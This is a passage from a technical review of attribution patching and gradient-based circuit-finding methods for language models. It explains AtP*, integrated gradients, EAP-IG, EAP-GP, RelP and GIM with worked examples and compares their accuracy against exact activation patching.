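In the sigmoid example, w falls from 0.9975 to 0.5 and the metric is 10w, so the gradient with respect to w is 10 and the estimate is −4.98. This is exact because the metric is linear in w. In a real model, the layers after the attention weights are not linear, so some error remains. Calculating the new weights for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. Changing one key affects the attention of all later positions, but at each position it scales all the other weights by the same factor, so the whole softmax doesn't have to be recomputed for each key.

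For cancellation, AtP\* uses a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores:

score = (|Δ̂₁| + |Δ̂₂| + … + |Δ̂_L|) / (L − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and Δ̂₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. If the head with a direct effect of −3 and an estimated total of −0.004 is in a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, and its whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, then blocking that layer changes the estimate to −3. The other 34 estimates stay at −0.004, and the final score is about 0.09. This is less than half of the true 0.2, but it is over twenty times the plain score and probably high enough for the head to be noticed.

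GradDrop gave higher ranks to a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked much too low. In two of the three most prominent cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop takes 36 backward passes in Pythia-12B rather than one, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute. Either way, it takes far less compute than a thousand exact patches.

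Both repairs can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A t-test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The check assumes that effects are roughly additive. If a component interacts strongly with others, the comparison is biased by the sum of those interactions times the inclusion probability, which is one reason to keep the subsets small. The check would still miss two components that can fully replace each other.

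### How AtP\* performed

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored either individual neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, separately at each position. A 15-token IOI prompt in Pythia-12B has about 86,000 of these attention components. They measured the true effects by exact patching, then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects.

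Plain attribution patching beat all the other alternatives tested, which included patching in random order, patching random subsets, and patching blocks of components and then searching within the blocks that mattered. AtP\* was even better at finding the last few important components. Plain attribution patching missed only a small minority of the important components, so a researcher who needs only 90% of them gains less from AtP\*'s corrections. The methods worked only slightly less well when the two prompts were unrelated text, which suggests that they don't depend on carefully matched prompts.

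GradDrop helped less when they averaged over 100 or 120 prompt pairs, because cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on the next. Their recommendations reflect this:

| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the attention repair |
| MLP neurons | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |

For edges they would leave out GradDrop altogether, since paths that cancel already show up as separate edges with opposite scores.

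The study tested rankings and did not report how close the scores were to the exact effects. AtP\* did notably worse on IOI when the patch went the other way, from the original prompt into the contrasting run, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. The attention repair recomputes only the first step after the patch, but Zhang and Wang later traced most of the error to how the network responds further downstream. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so their results don't show how much of the error it removes.

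### Where researchers rely on it, and where they gave up

In his original tests on GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching matched exact patching well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit. It also worked for whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and the points on a straight line between two tokens may have little meaning in the model. This is consistent with the trouble Syed and colleagues had with edges from the embeddings. The estimates were bad for the residual stream as a whole.

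Zhang and Wang's test is more recent and much broader, covering 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The errors are again for the five components with the largest exact effects.

| Task | Contrasting prompt | Models | Error of plain attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | names swapped | 5 | 15–22% |
| Greater-Than | one token replaced at random | 4 | 7–44% |
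| Factual recall | one token replaced at random | 5 | 42–69% |

The error doesn't seem to depend mainly on model size. On IOI it was 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, only slightly higher than for the far smaller GPT-2 small, and on Greater-Than it was much lower for Llama. The task matters more, although the tasks also used different corruptions, and a random token probably disturbs the activations more than a swapped name does. The type of corruption can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest error, 7% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, also came from a random token. Nanda had guessed that the method would do badly on behaviours that depend heavily on MLP layers, and factual recall is thought to be one of them.

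Attribution patching can produce a good ranking even when its estimates have large errors. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52%, but the estimated and exact rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 (where 1 would be the same order), the highest that Zhang and Wang report. The lowest was 0.35, for Pythia-410M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. The twelfth head in layer 4 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest exact effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. This accuracy may be good enough for a first look at which heads to study, but it clearly isn't enough to claim that a particular head plays no part.

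Some researchers have moved on from plain EAP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which compares circuits across five models and six tasks, instead uses EAP-IG and a method with modified backpropagation rules.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) went back to exact patching in *Failure by Interference*, a study of why seven language models make mistakes with closing parentheses in code. The models had to complete lines such as "print(str(str(123" with the right number of parentheses. In preliminary trials, EAP and similar approximations gave no circuits with reasonable faithfulness. Rai and colleagues don't diagnose the failure, and it may not have been due to estimation error, because even exact effects of single edges need not add up to a faithful circuit. They switched to patching attention heads exactly. Doing the same for the MLP neurons would have taken too much compute, so they kept every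 MLP layer in the circuit, which therefore could not show which neurons mattered.

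## Does averaging gradients along a path remove the error?

Averaging gradients along a path can make the estimate exact for a single component, but doing this separately for every component takes more compute than activation patching. The faster versions move many activations at once, so they no longer estimate Δ. They still tend to find better circuits than attribution patching.

### Integrated gradients

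*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG) to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. IG averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The averaging is meant to avoid zero scores where the output has levelled off.

The same idea works for activations. If a has several entries, the score of entry i is

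IGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ) dt

where t runs from 0 at the original activation to 1 at the patched one. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at t = 0.

The scores add up to the total change in the metric, a property called completeness. The proof applies the chain rule and then integrates both sides from t = 0 to t = 1:

d/dt M(a + tδ) = Σᵢ δᵢ × ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ)

M(a + δ) − M(a) = Σᵢ δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a + tδ) dt = Σᵢ IGᵢ

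In practice, we replace the integral with an average of the gradients at a few points along the path. In the earlier example, M(a) = 10·sigmoid(a) and a goes from 6 to 0. If we split this range into five equal parts, the midpoints are 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6, and the gradients there are 0.045, 0.146, 0.452, 1.217 and 2.288. Their average is 0.829. Multiplying it by δ = −6 gives −4.98, which matches the exact effect to two decimals, while attribution patching gave −0.15.

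With so few points, the result depends on where they are placed. Hanna and colleagues' formula uses the original end and four points in between, but not the contrasting end. In this example it gives −3.49, which is 30% too small. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten points, including the contrasting end but not the original one, which gives −5.72, or 15% too large.

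### Why the guarantee weakens inside a network

Completeness applies to activations that move together. If we move only one head's output and hold everything else fixed, the scores of its entries add up to that head's Δ, but if we move many heads together, the scores add up to their joint effect. When components interact, their individual Δs usually don't add up to the joint effect, so a method can't be complete across components and also match every Δ.

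An example that Sundararajan and colleagues used to compare IG with the Shapley value shows how averaging can leave an error. Let the metric be the smaller of two activations, M = min(a₁, a₂), with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3 on the original prompt and both 0 on the contrasting one. Patching either activation alone lowers M from 1 to 0, so both exact effects are −1. On the straight line between the two states, a₁ is always the smaller, so M depends only on a₁. IG therefore gives −1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, even though patching a₂ alone lowers M to 0. These scores add up to the joint effect of −1, as completeness requires. The Shapley value would give each activation −½.

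### Three ways to apply it to a language model

Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG, also known as EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two prompts at the input. For example, it can mix the vectors for "John" and "Mary" in a ratio of four to one. It runs the model on each of Z blends and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∂M/∂(input of v), measured on blend k

All edges share the same Z runs, each with a forward and a backward pass. With the blended prompts, the metric can also be the KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use.

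EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the whole change in the sender's output. A true path integral for the edge would instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the sender's output during that step. Suppose the gradient is 2 in the first half of the path and 0.5 in the second, and the sender's output falls by 1, all in the second half. The path integral is −0.5, but EAP-IG gives −1.25. EAP-IG scores therefore aren't guaranteed to add up to the total change in the metric.

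Marks and colleagues interpolate activations instead. They keep the original prompt as the input and move the activations in one layer from a towards a′, then repeat this for each layer. They need separate runs for each layer because changing an early layer also changes the later ones. The components within a layer move together, so each score is a share of the layer's joint effect. If the two components in the earlier OR example were heads in the same layer, the method would give each of them −1 instead of 0. This is a large error in estimating Δ, but it reveals two heads that patching one at a time would miss.

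Zhang and Wang also tested a version that integrates separately for each head. This is the only one of the three that estimates Δ itself.

| Version | What moves | Runs per prompt pair | Runs to score the heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 5 steps | What each score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | the whole prompt | Z | 5 | total change in the activation × average gradient over blended prompts |
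| Activations, layer by layer | all components in one layer | Z × layers | 160 | share of the layer's joint effect |
| Separate heads | one head | Z × heads | 5,120 | Δ |

Integrating separately for each head makes little sense as a shortcut. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head, while five steps of IG need five forward and five backward passes, or about 15 times as much compute. According to Zhang and Wang, ten steps take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. They used the method as a baseline for their own correction.

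The layer-by-layer version scores the heads of Llama-3.1-8B with about half as much compute as exact patching. Its 160 runs are equivalent to about 480 forward passes, while exact patching takes 1,024. The savings are much larger for smaller components such as MLP neurons. The model has 458,752 of them, and scoring them all also takes only 160 runs, so the method uses nearly a thousand times less compute than patching each neuron.

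### How much accuracy it adds

In Zhang and Wang's tests, separate integration with ten steps almost eliminated the error in some settings and barely changed it in others. The errors below are for the five heads with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG for each head, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% |
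| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The large errors are puzzling, because completeness implies that this version should approach Δ as the number of steps grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was no lower with about 40 steps (18.8%) than with 10, so using too few steps probably isn't the cause. A possible cause is that the integral and the reference patch did not measure exactly the same intervention.

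Marks and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they scored learned features in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and early in the residual stream, and interpolating activations made these estimates much more accurate. Nanda had trouble with plain gradients in roughly the same places, as did Syed and colleagues.

The evidence for EAP-IG is mixed. Hanna and colleagues compared its scores with the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on six tasks. The Pearson correlation was above 0.8 and higher than EAP's on every task. But EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG was better at picking out the edges with the largest exact effects only for lists of up to about 50 edges. A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few largest values, so these results fit the earlier finding that EAP-IG's advantage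 lies in a small number of important edges.

EAP-IG also needs few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 for IG on inputs. Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 for EAP-IG and found similarly faithful circuits at every setting above 2, so they chose 5 to leave a margin. They suggest that few steps may be enough because two matched prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image, or because finding a circuit doesn't require an accurate integral.

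A simpler baseline supports the second explanation. It averages two gradients, one from each prompt, without interpolation. It matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement, even though it can be a poor approximation of the integral. In the sigmoid example, it gives −7.57, which is 52% too large. EAP-IG with two steps takes about the same compute but produced worse circuits. It uses gradients from the original prompt and the halfway blend, but not from the contrasting prompt. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using gradient information from both prompts.

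### Choosing a different path

Completeness holds for any smooth path between the two ends, but the individual scores depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is simple and gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles, and they claimed that it is the only path with this symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites other researchers' counterexamples to the uniqueness claims and offers new sets of axioms that do single out IG. But axioms about fair division don't ensure that the points along the path are realistic. EAP-IG's path runs through blended embeddings, which Syed and colleagues suspected were strange inputs, and blended activations may also be states that the model never reaches.

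Many steps along a straight line can also fall in saturated regions, where the gradient is close to zero. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) plotted the gradient for one IOI edge and found it almost flat over the first and last fifths of the path. Flat stretches don't harm an exact integral, since the metric hardly changes there and they should contribute almost nothing. They matter when only five points are used and several fall within them.

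EAP-GP, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the model to choose the path:

1. Start at the original activation.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's output at the current point and its output with the contrasting activation.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance and move one unit in the direction that reduces it fastest.
4. Repeat for five steps, then average the gradients of the metric at the points visited and multiply by the total change u′ − u.

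Under this rule, the path may not end at the contrasting activation, because every step has the same length however far away that activation is. Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Its scores therefore aren't guaranteed to satisfy completeness, and the method has to be judged by the circuits it finds. The following results are for circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

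| Method | IOI: faithfulness | IOI: time | Greater-Than: faithfulness | Greater-Than: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, partly because building the path needs extra forward and backward passes. Its gain on IOI is large, and EAP-IG probably couldn't have matched it by using the same time to run more steps. But using EAP-IG with the KL divergence instead of the logit difference may give a similar gain in less time. Hanna and colleagues also saw EAP-IG level off at about 60% on IOI with the logit difference, but not with the KL divergence.

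Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful, whereas a good approximation to an integral should improve with more steps. They attribute the decline partly to unstable gradient directions near the contrasting activation. They tested only three sizes of GPT-2, so it is unclear how well the method works on newer models.

### A test on anchoring bias

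Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared EAP with EAP-IG on this bias in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and before each one they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or high number. The matched control prompt replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. Four orderings of the options gave 400 prompt pairs for the low number and 400 for the high one.

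The metric was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt and replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the prompt containing the number. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, with a maximum score of 1.

| Model | High number: EAP | High number: EAP-IG | Low number: EAP | Low number: EAP-IG |
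|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.923 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.966 | 0.862 | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.840 | 0.915 |

EAP-IG scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, and its advantage was largest in the instruction-tuned models. Scoring edges rather than whole components made a bigger difference. The best result for components, with or without IG, was 0.714, which was lower than the worst result for edges.

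These areas mostly describe large circuits, because circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the area. Researchers usually want much smaller circuits. With 5% of the edges, EAP-IG's circuit for the low number had a faithfulness of 0.917 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.408 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though Llama's area was 0.915.

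## Can changed backpropagation rules give better scores at the same cost?

Yes, but what they improve depends on the rules. On IOI, RelP tracks the exact effects of MLP layers and the residual stream much better than attribution patching does, using rules borrowed from an older method for explaining image classifiers. GIM, which uses different rules, finds more faithful circuits by one benchmark measure but is worse at estimating the exact effects of single heads.

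Both methods leave the forward pass alone, so the activations and the metric are those of the real model. They change only how the signal travels backwards. Attribution patching scores a component as ∇M(a) · δ, and these methods replace the gradient with another vector, ρ:

Δ̂ = ρ · δ

They still need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Relevance propagation

The rules in RelP come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015. LRP starts with the value of the metric and works backwards, dividing the amount at each layer, called relevance, among that layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Its guiding principle is that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

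In a linear layer, multiplying each activation by its ordinary gradient gives shares that add up to the metric M. If M = 2a₁ + 3a₂, with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, the shares are 8 and 3, and M is 11. In nonlinear layers, shares calculated this way usually have the wrong total. Normalisation is the worst case. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), the model divides it by its length of 5, and the metric is the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the shares are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. If we hold the length constant in the backward pass, the gradient is (0.2, 0), and the shares are 0.6 and 0.

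In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) combined LRP with attribution patching and called the result relevance patching. They listed a rule for each nonlinear part of a transformer but did not use all of these rules in their tests.

| Operation | Change to the backward pass | Problem it addresses | Models in the IOI tests that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | hold the scaling factor constant | shares cancel out | all eight |
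| Activation function | treat it as multiplication by a fixed number | slope differs from output divided by input | all eight |
| Gated product in an MLP layer | halve the gradient | each factor gets credit for the whole product | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | hold the attention weights constant | the weights also depend on the inputs | none |

Conservation does not guarantee accurate estimates of Δ. The shares add up correctly when we multiply ρ by the activation a, which amounts to comparing a with zero. RelP instead multiplies ρ by δ, the change between two prompts, so its shares are not guaranteed to add up correctly.

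SiLU, an activation function that many current models use, shows the difference. For an input a, its output is a × sigmoid(a), and the rule holds the sigmoid factor constant. If the metric is this output, the estimates are as follows.

| a | a′ | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |
| −2 | 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |

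The fixed multiplier is exact when the patch sets the activation to zero. When the activation moves only from 2 to 1, the ordinary gradient is better. Both estimates in the last row are poor, but only the fixed multiplier's has the right sign. Kramár and colleagues similarly found that freezing normalisation helped with large changes and often hurt with small ones.

### How well RelP tracks exact effects

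Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs, in which the contrasting prompt swapped the two names' roles. Each cell of the table gives two Pearson correlations with the exact effects, rounded to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
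| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
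| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. In the GPT-2 models, the two methods differ only in their rules for normalisation and activation functions, so these two rules must account for the whole gain. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test them separately. RelP's largest gains were in the residual stream and the MLP layers, including the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which is where Nanda had found plain gradients least reliable.

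These results are less reassuring about larger models, because none of RelP's correlations is above 0.63 for Qwen2-7B, by far the largest of the eight. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every score were half the exact effect. The test therefore shows that RelP is good at identifying which layers matter more, but not how large its errors are. Zhang and Wang measured error sizes but left RelP out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

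RelP also compares well with integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' experiment on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using 300 examples to find each circuit of learned features and 100 others to test it. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful when the circuits consisted of neurons instead of learned features. Like Marks and colleagues, they left the first third of the network out of the evaluation, so the result provides little evidence about early layers.

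Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama-3.1-8B, a model over a hundred times as large. RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, though not for features learned from the residual stream. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons found with RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of that behaviour.

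The rules take some work to apply because they depend on the architecture. A researcher using RelP has to choose a rule for each kind of layer and rewrite its backward pass, whereas attribution patching works on any differentiable model without changes.

### What frozen attention leaves out

If the backward pass treats the attention weights as constants, no signal flows through a head's queries and keys, so the scores omit every effect that works by changing where the head attends.

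Suppose a copying head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two names, whose values add +1 and −1 to the logit difference per unit of weight. Its contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If patching an earlier head changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the contribution falls to zero, so the earlier head's exact effect is −0.8. The attention rule freezes the weights, so it gives the earlier head a score of 0. In the IOI circuit, the heads that suppress attention to the repeated name are thought to work mainly this way, so the rule could miss an important part of the mechanism.

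RelP's good IOI results are not evidence against this objection, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule. Arora and colleagues used it, and their circuits still worked well in the unmodified model. If RelP had missed many neurons that act by redirecting attention, ablating those neurons should have damaged the behaviour. But subject–verb agreement may depend less on redirecting attention than IOI does.

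*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also ran RelP with constant attention weights, on six tasks in five models, and compared it with EAP-IG. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, their circuits shared an average of 23% of the components that appeared in either one (a Jaccard overlap of 0.23), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. At least one of the methods must be a poor guide to exact effects on these tasks, but the study did not measure exact effects.

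### Attention that repairs itself

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) kept the signal through the attention weights but changed how it passes through the softmax. They wanted to fix a problem that arises when a head attends to several positions that carry the same information.

Suppose a head has attention scores of 3.2, 3.2 and 0 for three positions. The first two positions have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0.

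| Positions removed from the softmax | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490, 0.490, 0.020 | 0.980 |
| First | 0, 0.961, 0.039 | 0.961 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing the first position lowers the output by only 0.019, because the softmax shifts nearly all of that position's weight to the second, which has the same value. Removing both lowers the output by 0.98, about 50 times as much. As in the OR case, one input backs up the other, but here the backup is part of the attention calculation.

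The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the metric changes with that weight, the gradient for the attention score aⱼ is

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where k runs over all the other positions. If two positions carry the same information, gⱼ − gₖ is zero for that pair, however large the weights are. In the example, only the third position contributes to the gradient for the first score, which is 0.490 × 0.020 × (1 − 0) = 0.0098.

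Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They looked for it among the most important 1% of attention weights and counted a case when all positions with a weight above 0.01 had nearly the same g. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Many of these inputs were long, such as Wikipedia passages with questions, so short test prompts like those for IOI may contain fewer.

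The saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues corrected for is a different problem from self-repair. When attention is saturated, patching one key has a large exact effect that the gradient misses. In self-repair, removing one position has a small effect, so a small gradient is correct if the aim is to estimate Δ. Edin and colleagues instead wanted scores that reflect the effect of changing several redundant positions together.

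### GIM's three changes

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recalculates the attention weights with a softmax temperature of 2, which means dividing the attention scores by 2 first. This spreads the weights more evenly.
2. It holds the scaling factor in normalisation constant, as RelP does.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP layer.

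In the example, the higher temperature changes the weights to 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. The product that determines the gradient for the first score rises from 0.0098 to 0.042. This is still far below the joint effect, but the position no longer looks negligible. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature by trying several on Gemma-2-2B with two datasets. The best temperature is somewhat different for other models and datasets, and very high temperatures make the scores worse.

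Their example for the third change is a query of 4X multiplied by a key of 5X. If X = 3, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Its gradient with respect to X is 120, so the gradient method predicts that setting X to zero will lower the product by 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true amount. Halving the gradient corrects the prediction to 180.

But halving helps only if the change is large. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120, and the halved gradient predicts 60. For a very small change, the ordinary gradient is almost exact, and halving makes it wrong by a factor of two. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing equally is a crude correction, because a single component may contribute mostly to the query or mostly to the key. The same objection applies to RelP's rule for gated MLP layers.

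They tested what each change contributes by using GIM to score input tokens instead of components, because this takes less compute. One measure was how far the model's output fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. Averaged equally over their six datasets and five models, the results were:

| Version | Average fall (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 |
| Without the higher softmax temperature | 0.66 |
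| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 |

The higher temperature, the new part of the method and its remedy for attention self-repair, made the least difference of the three changes. It helped somewhat more on a companion measure that removes the lowest-scoring tokens, but still less than the other two. Most of GIM's advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come from rules that already existed. The temperature may matter more for heads and edges, which this experiment did not test.

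For circuits, Edin and colleagues used the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, covering 11 combinations of model and task. One of its measures averages faithfulness over circuit sizes and gives higher scores to circuits that exceed the full model's logit difference. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It had the best score in every combination except IOI in GPT-2 small, where exact edge patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. The benchmark's other measure penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 on this measure, and EAP scored 0.08.

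GIM is thus better mainly at separating components that support the right answer from those that work against it. Edin and colleagues object to the second measure because it penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer. This objection is fair if we want to know what each component does, but the second measure is closer to what we need if the circuit should behave like the model.

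When Edin and colleagues scored the activations at each layer of three models separately, GIM clearly beat EAP-IG in the early layers, but EAP-IG was slightly better in the middle and late ones.

### Why GIM can find good circuits and still misjudge heads

GIM was less accurate than attribution patching in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tests on the heads with the largest exact effects. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error was 41% and attribution patching's was 44%.

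Zhang and Wang also checked the order of the scores, by counting how many of the heads with the largest exact effects each method placed in its own top 5 or top 10. GIM did worse in 17 of 18 comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it found 75% of the top five heads, while attribution patching found 88%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% and attribution patching found 46%. So GIM ranks heads by something other than their separate effects.

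The most likely explanation is that GIM moves the scores away from Δ and towards each component's share of a joint effect. The higher temperature is meant to give some credit to both components in the OR case, and halving the gradients removes the double counting in the AND case. Both corrections count as errors if the reference is activation patching of one head at a time. But a faithfulness test ablates the backups too, so a component's share of the joint effect may be the better guide to what the circuit should keep. The units also differ, since the circuit benchmark ranked edges and Zhang and Wang scored whole heads.

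The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because Zhang and Wang may not have tested the full method. They followed the public code, but the only change they describe is to the softmax. Edin and colleagues found that adding only the higher temperature to plain gradients helped in some cases and hurt in others, and that the three changes worked much better together. But halving the gradients would probably make the estimates of separate effects worse, so the full method might not have done better in this test.

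Second, the result depends on which components one measures. Zhang and Wang also ran a smaller test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, which seems to have covered components with effects of all sizes. There, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching, at 2.6% against 4.4% for attention heads and 31.4% against 35.2% for neurons measured before their activation function. GIM may therefore do little harm to estimates for the typical head but misjudge the few heads with the largest effects.

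The evidence that GIM measures joint effects is also indirect. Edin and colleagues showed that the higher temperature brings the attribution scores closer to the effect of ablating the two largest attention scores together. They did not make the same comparison for heads. That would require patching groups of heads together and checking whether GIM predicts the result better than attribution patching does.

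## Can unreliable scores be detected and corrected?

Unreliable scores can be only partly detected and corrected. Attribution patching uses the slope of the metric at the original activation and ignores how that slope changes as the activation moves toward its patched value. Zhang and Wang estimate this change and use it both to flag doubtful scores and to correct them. Their correction removes most of the error on some tasks and very little on others, and correcting one component this way takes more compute than patching it exactly. Guided-AP, a later method from the same researchers, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their scores to adjust the scores of the others.

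### The second-order correction

The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching stops after the slope. With the next term added, it reads

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for entry i of the activation changes as entry j changes. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies every Hᵢⱼ by δᵢ and δⱼ and adds up the results. Φ stands for all the higher-order terms. Subtracting M(a) and the attribution patching estimate from both sides leaves the estimation error:

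E = Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

If Φ is small, adding ½ δᵀHδ to the score removes most of the error.

The output of one MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries at each position, so its H has nearly 17 million. But the correction needs only the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and we can compute this without ever forming H:

1. Run the usual backward pass to get ∇M(a), and keep a record of the calculation.
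2. Multiply the gradient by δ, held constant. This gives a single number, s = ∇M(a) · δ, which is the attribution patching score.
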